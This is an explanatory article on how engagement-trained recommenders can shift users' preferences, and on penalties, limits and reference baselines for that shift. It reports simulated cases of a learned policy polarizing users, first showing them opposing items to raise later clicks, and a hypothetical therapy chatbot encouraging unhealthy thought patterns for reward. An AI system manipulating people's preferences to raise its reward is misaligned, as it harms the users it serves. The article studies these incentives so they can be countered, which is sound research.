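# Penalties and constraints against preference shift in recommender training

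## How engagement training can change what users want

A recommender system is software that picks which videos, posts, articles or products a person will see next, as on Netflix, YouTube and X. These systems learn mostly from records of what people did with earlier recommendations, and are usually trained to increase engagement, such as clicks, likes and time spent. What someone watches this month affects what they want to watch next month, so a system rewarded for engagement over a long period can gain by finding items that suit a person's tastes, but also by shifting those tastes towards items that are easier to supply. Since about 2020, machine learning researchers have looked for training methods that discourage this shifting while still letting the system match people's tastes.

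### Slates, choices and hidden preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) model the problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. At each step, the user sees a set of items, called a slate, and chooses one. The recommender policy is the rule that selects the next slate based on the history of slates and choices so far. The user's preferences are a list of numbers, *u*, with one weight for each feature an item might have, and every item has a matching list, *x*. Engagement, *u·x*, is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. It is high when the item's features match what the user likes at that moment.

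The logs record slates and choices but not the preferences *u*, which are part of the user's internal state and change from step to step, partly in response to the slates. A choice model gives the probability of each choice from a slate, given the user's current preferences. In a common version, this probability rises exponentially with engagement, and a separate parameter sets how consistently the user chooses the best match.

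Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with repeated decisions of this sort. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, spell out the translation: the state is the user together with the history of interactions, the action is the item or items shown, the reward is the user's response, and the transition is whatever the recommendation does to the state. The algorithm searches for the policy with the largest expected value of

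r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0 only the next response matters, and the training is myopic. Long-horizon training sets γ near 1, or simply adds up engagement over many steps.

Some platforms already train for more than the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest credits a recommendation with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, with less credit the later they come. Pinterest uses supervised learning because full reinforcement learning is hard to run at its scale. Rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of successful sessions by only 0.36%.

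### Why moving a taste can pay

When engagement is summed over time, the user scores each step with the preferences they hold at that step, so a policy that changes the preferences also changes the scores. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a user called Bob, whom a system can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob dislikes the first exposure and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer, who sincerely scores each further exposure at +100. The total over H steps is 100(H − 2), so from three steps onwards the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, although the original Bob would have wanted the system never to show him such material.

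The argument that engagement training changes users' tastes depends on some tastes being worth more to the recommender than others, and real tastes may not differ enough in this way. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues suggest two reasons why they might. The platform may hold more content for some tastes, and a strong liking for one type of item produces more engagement than a lukewarm interest in several. The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularized a third reason, predictability, in *Human Compatible*. He argued that people with more extreme political views click more predictably, so a click-maximizing algorithm gains from making people extreme. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a forum thread that opens with Russell's passage, zdgroff (2021) accepted the argument in principle but doubted that it described the systems of the time. Making a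 person more predictable is hard, and any gain might be lost in noise and be much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already click on.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) explains how the gain from shifting users' preferences would reach the training signal. In its example, two students have each clicked on the same three articles about university politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. The platform has identical records of the two students. But the student interested in politics is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next, so that click must depend on the user's actual interests, which are not in the record.

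Recommendations also change users' interests, which raises or lowers the chance that users click on later items. Designers intend the recommender to earn reward by showing items that users click on, but it can also earn reward by changing users' interests so that they click more later. Training maximizes total reward without distinguishing between these two sources.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use "user tampering" to mean increasing reward by changing users' interests. Tampering is *learnable* when the system can influence a user's interests and would raise its expected reward by doing so. A system *exploits* tampering when, in at least one situation, its trained policy recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later interests.

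### A simulated recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a very small simulated environment to test whether a standard algorithm would find such an opportunity. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source of political articles. It earns 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.999. The recommender sees only six running counts, which record how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. The user's hidden preferences are three click probabilities, one per source, and the five types of user start with these probabilities.

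| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Only one rule changes these numbers. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing item, that user's probability of clicking on left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor that is above 1 on average. Right-wing users react the same way to left-wing items, and centrists do not react. The idea comes from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the probabilities at 0.75, an admittedly arbitrary figure, so that no user would click on every item from their own side.

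Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with plain Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each state, corrects the estimates with experience, and eventually chooses the action with the highest estimate. Industrial systems tend to use a version with neural networks, but the plain version provably converges on the best policy, and the researchers wanted to know whether that policy was manipulative. Each training episode began with a user drawn at random from the five types. After training, they ran the policy for 10,000 episodes on each type.

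With left-wing users, the policy spent most of the first quarter of the episode showing centrist and left-wing items, and the users' responses showed which way they leaned. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing items, which these users click on only about one time in ten. In the second half it switched to left-wing items and collected the clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whose preferences no recommendation could change, got recommendations that matched those preferences.

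The middle phase loses clicks in the short term but increases the total, as rough arithmetic shows. A strong-left user whose preferences stay the same yields 30 × 0.4 = 12 expected clicks from left-wing items. Suppose that eight right-wing items are enough to push the user to the cap. They bring in 0.8 clicks, and the remaining 22 recommendations bring in 22 × 0.75 = 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A myopic policy that knew this user's tastes would never show the right-wing items, since each one immediately yields 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing item.

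The pattern held for types of user that were absent from training, including one with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing items and very little interest in anything else. Repeated retraining also produced the same policy each time. Kasirzadeh and Evans emphasize a further comparison, with a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first ten steps and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned about as much reward as the learned policy, and they conclude that safer policies with similar rewards exist but that training did not produce them. This conclusion seems a little too strong, because ten random picks among three sources include about three opposing items on average. The baseline therefore polarizes people too, though by accident, and some of its reward presumably comes from that.

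The experiment cannot show how often any of this happens outside it. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarization rule into the simulation, so an incentive to polarize was there from the start. They found that an ordinary algorithm, with no model of the user's mind and only six counts as input, learns to give up clicks for a quarter of the episode to get more later. They acknowledge that the simulation had few sources, short episodes, and simple users whose tastes never changed for outside reasons, and that they did not test the neural-network version.

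### Incentive and side effect

Preferences can also shift without any such strategy. In the forum thread, the commenter reallyeli gave a simpler explanation of online radicalization than Russell's: people click on extreme political content, so a click-maximizing system shows it to them, and they become more extreme as a result. This explanation doesn't require the system to benefit later from the change. The commenter also suggested asking whether training would still select the same model if extreme content did not make people more predictable. If so, the shift is a by-product.

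This is close to the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation, but that definition is slightly too broad to settle the matter. In their setup, a left-wing user becomes more likely to click on left-wing items after a run of opposing ones, so even a myopic policy could respond to some click histories differently than it would if tastes were fixed. The policy would be adapting to a shift without being rewarded for causing one, yet the difference could still count as tampering under the definition.

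In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the learning algorithm, given enough capacity and experience, would come to adopt the behaviour more often than chance, and *pursued* if the learner does so. For a myopic recommender, the incentive to shift preferences may well be present, but it stays hidden, meaning it is not revealed, because a shift can improve only later performance, which myopic training ignores. They add that hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, which "may still occur incidentally".

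Dean and Morgenstern's model shows how easily recommendations can change preferences. It represents preferences and items as vectors of length one, and the user's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between them. After each recommendation, the preference vector turns towards an item the user likes, or away from one the user dislikes, by an amount proportional to the affinity. If a system keeps recommending a single item with a starting affinity of 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the affinity rises to about 0.83 after ten recommendations and 0.97 after twenty. In this model, repeating any mildly agreeable item often enough makes the user want it strongly, even if the system has no plan to change the user's preferences. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a recommender that never shows harmful content itself, and shows that maximizing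 click-through alone can still shift users' interests in ways that make them more likely to consume such content.

In simulations by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, long-horizon training drove the preferences of a whole group of users to one spot. A myopic policy pushed them in the same direction, but less far, so myopic training reduces the risk of preference shift without removing it.

Keeping a system myopic is also harder than it sounds. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender in which showing an article always raises interest in its topic, and users drift towards or away from the service depending on how much they like what they see. They then added an outer training loop that replaced the weakest of 20 recommenders with copies of the strongest every ten steps. With this loop, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. At accuracies above 60%,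 recommenders trained with the outer loop caused more shift than ordinary ones with the same accuracy. This is the best evidence in these simulations that an incentive to change users' interests contributed to the shift, because a side effect of accurate recommendation would have appeared equally in both groups. A company may create a similar but slower outer loop if it trains a myopic system and then keeps whichever version has the best figures after a month.

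### How much is known about real users

All the results above come from simulations or mathematical models. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured", and later field experiments have measured only part of it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement and made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold Republican policy priorities. Switching it off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect, probably in part because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm led them to. Partisanship and hostility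 between the parties did not change in either group.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 9,000 people slanted recommendations on a site built to look like YouTube and detected no polarization, though they cannot rule out effects of longer exposure (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). Still, a feed can modestly shift some opinions, at least on X in 2023. Neither experiment can show whether a shift in opinion made users more profitable to serve, or whether training had favoured the algorithm for that reason.

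### Charging for the shift or limiting it

A designer who worries about side effects as well as incentives has reason to penalize or limit the shift itself. This requires an estimate of the induced preference shift, the part of the change in preferences that is due to the recommender policy. To estimate it, the designer compares the predicted course of preferences over time with a reference trajectory, a course they trust to be harmless. They can then subtract from the engagement reward a shift penalty that grows with the distance between the two courses, so that the policy shifts preferences only where the extra engagement outweighs the penalty. Alternatively, they can set a shift limit, the largest distance allowed, and look for the most engaging policy within it. Because preferences are hidden, both methods rely on a user model, usually one learned from logs. Another approach removes the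 incentive by scoring recommendations against preferences that the system did not influence, but it neither penalizes nor limits any shift that remains.

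## Predicting preferences under a recommender not yet deployed

The user model has to predict how preferences would shift under a policy that no user has yet encountered. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes two ways to model how recommendations change people. Researchers can adopt an existing rule from psychology or opinion dynamics, as Dean and Morgenstern do, or learn the pattern from data. Carroll and colleagues learn it from the slates and choices that a platform already logs. They still assume a model of how users choose, whereas earlier simulations of preference shift assumed the whole process by which users change.

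### From logged choices to beliefs about preferences

The method treats each user as having an internal state, *z*, which includes the preferences *u* and anything else that affects later behaviour, such as what the user expects to see next. The next state depends on the current state and on the slate. This is a hidden Markov model, meaning that the state changes over time and only its effects are visible. The probabilities of moving between states also vary from step to step, because the policy picks each slate in response to everything that came before.

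A designer who knew the rules by which a user's preferences change could calculate the exact probability of each state the user might be in. After each logged choice, they would raise the probability of the states that make that choice likely, then apply the rules to move all the probabilities one step forward. After the log ended, they would repeat only the forward step, using the new policy's slates. No method could extract more information from the same log, so Carroll and colleagues use this exact inference as their benchmark. But no platform knows the rules, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the result.

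The network is a transformer, the design behind modern language models, which suits sequences of varying length. It takes a user's slates and choices up to step *t* and outputs a belief about the user's preferences at step *t* + 1, meaning a probability for each set of preferences the user might have. The log contains no preferences to check this belief against. It does contain the user's next choice, and the choice model links the two:

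P(choice *x* | next slate, history) = Σ P(*x* | next slate, *u*) · P(*u* | history)

The sum runs over all possible preferences *u*. Suppose the belief gives a 70% chance that the user is a jazz fan and a 30% chance that they are a football fan, and the choice model predicts that a fan offered one item of each kind picks their favourite 90% of the time. The predicted chance of a jazz choice is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If the logged choice was football, training adjusts the network so that similar histories lead to a stronger belief that the user is a football fan.

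The choice model stays fixed during training, so the network can improve its predictions of choices only by changing its estimates of preferences. If a run of football slates tends to turn people into football fans, the network will predict badly unless its estimates shift in the same way. In this sense it learns implicitly how preferences change, without being given a rule.

### Simulating a new policy

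Once trained, the network can stand in for users. To estimate what a new policy would do to someone with *T* logged steps, Carroll and colleagues start with the logged history and repeat four steps:

1. Obtain the network's belief about the user's next preferences.
2. Sample the next slate from the new policy.
3. Sample a choice from that slate, using the belief and the choice model.
4. Add the slate and the choice to the history, as if they had really happened.

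They continue to some later step *H*, run the simulation many times, and average the beliefs at each step. They need many runs because the policy reacts to the user's choices, which can differ from run to run. In the example above, about two thirds of the runs would begin with a jazz choice, and a policy that offers more of whatever the user picked last would then offer more jazz in those runs than in the others. The averaged beliefs give a distribution over the preferences the user could end up with.

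The simulation can also start with no history. The network then begins with its prior over users, and each run amounts to drawing a random new user and following them. Together, the runs predict how a policy would shift preferences across a whole population.

The procedure relies on the network producing sensible beliefs for histories that the old policies never produced. Carroll and colleagues think this is a reasonable hope if the logs come from many different policies, as they probably would on a real platform. Errors can also build up because each simulated choice becomes part of the input for the next prediction.

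### Replaying a user's history

If an earlier policy has already pushed a user to an extreme, forward simulation starts from that extreme and does not count the damage already done as a shift. To include it, the designer has to estimate what the user's preferences would have been if another policy had served them from the beginning. Carroll and colleagues call this counterfactual preference estimation.

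During training, a simulated user interacts with the policy that is learning. At every step, the shift penalty compares the user's preferences with those the same user would have had by then under the reference policy. The latter must be predicted, because the user's only history comes from the learning policy. A population average would be a poor substitute, since a lifelong jazz fan who receives jazz would look like someone whose tastes the system had shifted.

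The log never contains the same user's life under two policies, so no network can train on the counterfactual directly. Carroll and colleagues split the task between two further networks. An initial-preference network estimates *u*₀, the preferences the user had at the first step. It learns in the same way as the forward model but in the opposite direction: from everything that happened after the first step, it forms a belief about *u*₀ that should predict the first choice. Since that choice is the training target, the input has to leave it out. Carroll and colleagues bring it back afterwards with Bayes' rule:

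P(*u*₀ | whole history) ∝ P(first choice | first slate, *u*₀) · P(*u*₀ | later history)

The formula is a little rough because it treats the first slate as irrelevant to the user's later behaviour once *u*₀ is known, although the method assumes that slates change people.

A replay network then takes the belief about *u*₀ as an additional input and learns to reconstruct what the user did next in the log. If it can do this for many users with different starting points, it should have learned how preferences develop from a given start. Simulating from the first step with this network and another policy's slates gives an estimate of what would have happened under that policy.

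The initial-preference network recovers only the preferences in a user's initial state *z*₀, whereas a designer who knew the rules by which the state changes could recover a belief about all of it. Two users with the same tastes but different expectations would therefore look identical to the replay network at the start.

The experiments used a simplified version of this procedure. The reference policy always shows the same slate, with every type of content in equal proportion, so users' choices don't affect what they see next. Carroll and colleagues could therefore skip simulating choices and train the network to output the counterfactual belief for any step directly. A reference policy that adapted to its users would require the full procedure, which the experiments did not test.

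Dean and Morgenstern study a related inference problem in a model where the rule of preference change is known. They give conditions under which a user's reactions to recommendations reveal the user's initial preferences. They point out that this is difficult because every recommendation that reveals something about the user also changes the user's preferences. The reactions are also informative only about features that the recommended items have. If the system never recommends anything about gardening, the log holds no direct evidence of whether the user liked gardening. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026), a tutorial on learning and controlling systems of this kind, includes preference dynamics among its examples. In such systems, the measurement can depend jointly on the hidden state and the input, as a click depends on the user's taste and the item shown.

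### Why the choice model has to be assumed

Carroll and colleagues call the assumption of a known choice model "almost a necessity". Without it, the network would have to learn both what people like and how those preferences lead to choices from the same record of choices. They reject the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard method for learning both parts of a hidden Markov model at once, because it requires linear dynamics and a hidden state of known size, and they expect neither for real users. A designer could avoid the problem by predicting only behaviour and measuring shifts in it, but would then have no estimate of the preferences they want to protect.

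The commonly used logit model makes the probability of choosing an item proportional to exp(β *u·x*), where β measures how consistently the user chooses. Only the product of β and *u* affects the probabilities. If one user has the same preferences as another at half the strength but chooses twice as consistently, the two have the same choice probabilities on every slate, so logged data can't be used to distinguish them. Their engagement still differs by a factor of two, so the modeler has to assume a scale for β or *u*.

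*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) relaxes the assumption in a simpler setting. It models a user as adding random noise to each item's appeal and picking the item with the highest total. The distribution of the noise determines the choice model, and one particular distribution gives the logit model.

The shape makes a practical difference. In one example, the logit and exponomial models both predict that a user choosing between items A and B will pick A 88.1% of the time. When a third item is added, both models give it a 24.5% chance of being chosen, but B's chance falls from 11.9% to 9.0% under the logit model and to 5.3% under the exponomial model. The logit model reduces every existing item's probability by the same proportion when a new item is added, while the exponomial model reduces the weaker items'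 probabilities by a larger proportion.

Krause and Oosterhuis estimate the shape of the noise together with the preferences. On synthetic data with 500 users making up to 500 choices each, their method recovered the true shapes fairly well. But the preferences in those data never change, and the noise is independent across items. A user whose preferences shift after every slate does not provide hundreds of choices made with the same preferences.

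Even with the correct choice model, different beliefs about preferences can predict the same choices. For example, one belief might be that a user is indifferent between jazz, football and cooking, and another that the user is a devoted fan of either jazz or football, with equal probability. When the slate offers jazz and football, both beliefs predict a 50% chance of jazz. When it offers jazz and cooking, the first still predicts 50%, but the second predicts about 70%, because a jazz fan picks jazz 90% of the time and a football fan picks it half the time. Varied slates in the log therefore help, but the log may not contain the slates needed to tell the beliefs apart.

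In Krause and Oosterhuis's synthetic data, when the exponomial model was the true one, the logit model predicted choices as accurately as the correct model (53.9%). But its estimate of what users would choose from the whole catalogue was over four times further from the truth than the correct model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the correct belief may be impossible to identify, but report that this did not cause trouble in their experiments. They attribute this to the form of the network's output, a weighted mixture of four bell-shaped curves wrapped around a circle. That form suited their simulated users, whose preferences are positions on a circle and start out spread around one position in a bell shape. The result is mildly reassuring at best, because nobody knows the right form for real tastes.

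### Simulated users on a circle

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences they could look up. The networks were given only slates and choices. Preferences *u* and items *x* are both directions in a plane, represented as angles on a circle divided into 36 bins of 10°. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the user's preferences and the chosen item, so it ranges from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for opposite directions. Content is spread evenly around the circle. A slate gives the proportion of each type of item, for example mostly items near 60° with fewer further away. A user's chance of choosing a type of item is proportional to its share of the slate times exp(β *u·x*). Users always choose something because the simulation has no option to leave.

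The consistency parameter β depends on the user's preferences. It peaks at 80°, where it equals 1, and at 270°, where it equals 4. Given a slate with equal amounts of every type of content, a user at 80° would have an average engagement of about 0.45 per step, and a user at 270° about 0.86. The recommender can therefore get nearly twice as much engagement from the second user without matching content to them any better. This builds in the gain from predictability that Russell described, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that a long-horizon policy would act on the resulting incentive. Users start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°, which is much closer to the peak at 80°.

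The rule for how preferences change comes from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, propose that people partly choose their worldviews, and that they weigh how a future outcome would look from their present worldview against how it would look from the one they might adopt. In the simplest version of the theory, a person expects to keep the new worldview for good and picks the one with the highest value of

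λ · (value of the outcome judged by the current worldview) + (1 − λ) · (value judged by the new one)

The outcome is whatever the person would do with the new worldview. People thus have a reason to adopt tastes that the world will satisfy, but only if they would not now find the results too unattractive. Carroll and colleagues use preferences in place of worldviews and engagement in place of values, and they make the choice random, with more valuable preferences more likely to be chosen. They set λ, the weight on present tastes, to 0.9.

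The model also lets slates affect this choice. Users expect future slates to resemble the present one, with its most common items exaggerated. To form this expectation, a user cubes each item's share of the slate and rescales the results to add up to one. After a slate with 60% of one type and 40% of another, they expect about 77% of the first type and 23% of the second. A recommender that keeps showing one type of content can therefore convince users that they will see little else, which makes it convenient to prefer that content. The slate changes the user's preferences regardless of which item they pick.

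The log contains 10 steps for each of 10,000 users. Carroll and colleagues trained on 7,500 of these trajectories and tested on the other 2,500. For half of the users, the logging policy chose at random from a large set of slates, each concentrated on one part of the circle. For the other half, it showed the evenly mixed slate 80% of the time and a random concentrated slate otherwise. Carroll and colleagues wanted the log to be similar but not identical to what the reference policy would produce, which always shows the evenly mixed slate.

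The resemblance is fairly close. If the policy drew each slate independently, about 11% of the users in the second half (some 500) saw the even mixture at all ten steps, so their histories are what the reference policy would have produced. The test of whether the networks could handle a policy missing from the log was therefore easier than it sounds, at least for this policy.

### How close the predictions came

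Carroll and colleagues compared the forward predictions for the held-out users with those of a random predictor and of exact inference, which uses the true rules by which preferences change. Given the correct choice model, the network predicted the next preferences and the next choice about as well as exact inference did, and the results remained reasonably good when they made the choice model moderately wrong. The results for estimating initial preferences were similar. The network's loss on preferences, which measures how much probability it gave to the wrong answers, was slightly higher than exact inference's. Its accuracy was also very slightly higher, which they attributed to chance.

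Even a network that matches exact inference can't determine an erratic user's preferences precisely, because the user's choices give little information about them. By the logit formula, a user with preferences at 80° who receives an even mixture picks an item more than 90° away from their own preferences about one time in five. For a user at 270°, this happens less than one time in a hundred. Ten choices by the user at 80° therefore leave a lot of uncertainty about that user's preferences.

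To test predictions for a different policy, Carroll and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with no history, who received the evenly mixed slate throughout. They compared these users with 1,000 of the true simulated users under the same slates, and the predicted distribution of preferences developed much as the true one did. This is encouraging for a designer who wants to know how a policy would change a population's preferences. It is weaker evidence about individuals, since errors for different users can cancel out in a population average.

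To test predictions for individual users, Carroll and colleagues estimated each held-out user's initial preferences from their logged history, had the replay network predict how those preferences would have developed under the evenly mixed slate, and compared the prediction with what the simulator produced for the same user. The networks did somewhat worse here than on the other tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is likely because the replay starts from an approximate estimate of the initial preferences and has to predict the effects of a policy other than the one that produced the user's history. Both problems would apply on a real platform and would probably be worse there, since Carroll and colleagues expect that real users' preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and that capturing this might take much more data, and more varied data. The shift penalty uses this prediction,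 the least accurate of those tested, at every step of training.

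## Choosing the preferences to compare against

A user model can predict how someone's preferences would have developed under another policy, but the designer still has to decide which policy, or which course of preferences, to compare against. Carroll and colleagues list a few preference shifts that they somewhat trust, and treat a large departure from all of them as suspect. They don't try to define good and bad shifts.

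Research on the side effects of AI systems faces the same choice of a "baseline", the state of the world against which a system's effects are measured. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that a poor baseline can create bad incentives. These include interference, where the system gains by preventing changes it did not cause, and offsetting, where it gains by undoing the effects of its own useful work. Both can also arise when the baseline is a set of preferences.

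### The preferences the user began with

The simplest reference trajectory holds the user's initial preferences *u*₀ constant. The designer needs only an estimate of *u*₀ and doesn't have to simulate another policy.

With this reference, the recommender can show a jazz fan jazz indefinitely without penalty. The penalty applies to every change in preferences, whether it comes from the recommender, from a friend or from growing older. The recommender can therefore reduce its penalty by preventing changes that would have happened without it, which is interference. Carroll and colleagues call the proposal "very crude" and note that a system trained only to stay near *u*₀ would actively try to keep preferences static.

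In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy thought patterns. Without the chatbot's influence, Charlie would later have questioned these patterns. But the chatbot gets more reward for encouraging them, because its reward is based on Charlie's initial preferences.

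### Random slates

The reference preferences can change over time, as people's tastes do. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare against the preferences someone would develop if they had access to all content, could take it all in, and chose freely. Nobody has data on such a person, so they substitute a user who receives random slates, and call the change in that user's preferences the natural preference shift. A recommender can change what people believe is available by choosing what to show them, and random slates at least prevent the policy from doing this.

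For each user, the replay network predicts a distribution over the preferences they would hold at each step under random slates, and the comparison averages over that distribution. The recommender is not penalized when a user tires of jazz if people with similar initial tastes also tire of it under random slates. The penalty applies to shifts that happen only because the recommender selects what the user sees.

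Random slates also shift users' preferences, however. In the simulation, long-horizon training drives users from around 130° towards the higher peak in engagement, at 270°, while random slates move them towards the lower one, at 80°. This happens because simulated users choose new preferences by a rule that gives most weight to their present tastes. For a user at 130° who expects an even mixture of content, adopting the nearby tastes at 80° has a value of about 0.30 under this rule, while adopting the distant ones at 270° has a value of about −0.51.

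Carroll and colleagues point out that higher engagement at 270° does not necessarily make it a better place to end up. But nothing in the simulation makes 80° better either. The natural shift leads there because of where they put the peaks.

Random slates reproduce the mix of the catalogue, which would add another source of bias on a real platform. The simulation avoids this by spreading content evenly around the circle. If most of a catalogue were sport, simulated users would expect even more sport than it holds, because they exaggerate whatever is most common. They would then have a reason to become sports fans, and the reference would include that shift as if it were natural.

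### A trusted policy or an assumed drift

A designer might trust policies other than random slates. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, recommend choosing any trustworthy default policy and simulating how preferences would develop under it. The default could be a chronological feed, a selection by human editors or an older version of the recommender. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that the right default depends on the setting. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, but for an educational one they suggest comparing against a human tutor, whose pupils' interests can change a great deal.

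This reference permits any shift that the trusted policy would also cause, including harmful ones. The side-effects paper describes the same weakness: an agent pays no penalty for damage that would also have occurred if it had done nothing. Doing nothing can also be a bad default, as it would be for an agent driving a car. The paper suggests following the road instead, but concedes that such defaults are hard to define without reference to a particular task. Recommenders have the same difficulty because a feed has to contain something, and even a chronological feed will be angry if the user follows only angry accounts.

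The method also requires a user model that is accurate under the trusted policy. Such a model is easier to build for a policy the platform has already run, because the logs record how people responded to it.

When simulation is not possible, Farquhar and colleagues suggest assuming a rule for how preferences drift. In their simulated news recommender, the rule slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite type of article at every step. A reader who favours politics can come to like it more, but a switch to sport counts as a departure from the rule. The rule takes little computation, but it works only if the designer already knows how preferences develop without interference, which is much of what the designer is trying to find out. As a last resort, they suggest holding preferences fixed, but only where the designer can record the preferences and expects them to change little.

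Farquhar and colleagues add that no reference may depend, even indirectly, on the action that the training is evaluating, because the recommender could then increase its reward by changing the reference. Carroll and colleagues' estimate of *u*₀ does not strictly meet this condition. It is based on the user's choices from the learning policy's own slates, so a policy could in principle lower its penalty by showing slates that lead the network to misestimate the user's initial preferences. With exact inference, these errors would average out over many users, but with a learned network they are not guaranteed to.

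### Where opinions settle without a recommender

Models of opinion in social networks offer a reference that requires no replay. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, use the equilibrium that a population would reach without recommendations, as part of a control problem that also rewards engagement. Each person's opinion on a topic moves under four influences: the opinions of their neighbours in the network, their own inner belief, their opinions on related topics, and the recommendation. Without the recommendation, the opinions *x* change at the rate *Ax* + *d*. The matrix *A* combines the network, the links between topics and the strength of each person's attachment to their inner beliefs, while *d* holds the inner beliefs weighted by that attachment. Opinions stop moving at

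*x*ₑq = −*A*⁻¹*d*

Suppose two people have inner beliefs of 1 and 0 on a topic. If each person's inner belief and neighbour pull equally hard, their opinions settle at 2/3 and 1/3. If the neighbour's pull is four times as strong, they settle at 5/9 and 4/9. With this reference, people can move towards their friends without penalty, by an amount that depends on the network, but lasting moves in any other direction are penalized.

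The equilibrium is a single point rather than a path over time, so a person who starts at 1 is already 1/3 away from it on the first day. The recommender can reduce its penalty by moving that person towards 2/3 faster than their friends would have.

Mariano and Frasca assume that the network and the other influences are known and constant, but acknowledge that a platform would have to estimate them from sparse and noisy data. The network may also reflect earlier recommendations. In the field experiment on X, people probably kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to, so an equilibrium computed from today's network would include some of the algorithm's influence.

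### Using two references together

Carroll and colleagues use both the initial preferences and the natural shift in training. The recommender earns reward for how well each item a simulated user chooses matches the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had under random slates, all weighted equally. They describe this as "hedging our bets" about how much to penalize a preference shift. Engagement training implicitly sets that penalty at zero.

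Adding the match scores for both references is stricter than accepting preferences that stay near either one. Suppose a user began at 130° and the natural shift has reached 80°. An item at either angle matches one reference perfectly and the other at cos 50°, for a total of 1.64. An item at 105° matches both at cos 25°, for a total of 1.81. The total is therefore highest for tastes halfway between the references, which neither reference contains. A designer who wanted a safe set around each reference would use the distance to the nearer one, so that a user could follow either course without penalty.

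### The user who takes up politics

Kasirzadeh and Evans raise an objection to training on a fixed model of a user's preferences. If a user becomes interested in politics of their own accord, a recommender that relies on the old model will serve them poorly by continuing to offer few political items, even if they click on those items whenever they appear. To avoid this, the designer would have to simulate how preferences develop organically without making the model depend on the user's actual behaviour, since the recommender influences that behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit Carroll and colleagues with progress on this but say the field needs a better understanding of how preferences shift naturally.

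The natural shift answers part of the objection because it lets tastes move. But it predicts how the tastes of people who started out similar would change under random slates, and this user's interest may have come from an election or a new friend. Suppose a former jazz fan now cares only about politics, and 5% of similar jazz fans would have made the same change under random slates. Suppose also that a political item scores 1 against political tastes and 0 against jazz tastes, and a jazz item scores the reverse.

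If the natural shift is the only reference and has the same weight as current engagement, a political item scores 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 and a jazz item scores 0 + 0.95 = 0.95, so the recommender narrowly favors politics. Adding the initial preferences reverses the result, because the jazz item now scores 1.95 and the political one still scores 1.05. With the equal weights that Carroll and colleagues used, the recommender would switch to politics only if more than half of similar users would have switched anyway, so the objection applies again almost in full.

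In practice the error might be smaller, because the estimate of initial preferences uses all of the user's later choices. If someone keeps picking politics from slates that contain little of it, the network may estimate that they liked politics from the start, and both references then move towards politics. The user would get suitable recommendations because the estimate of their initial preferences was wrong.

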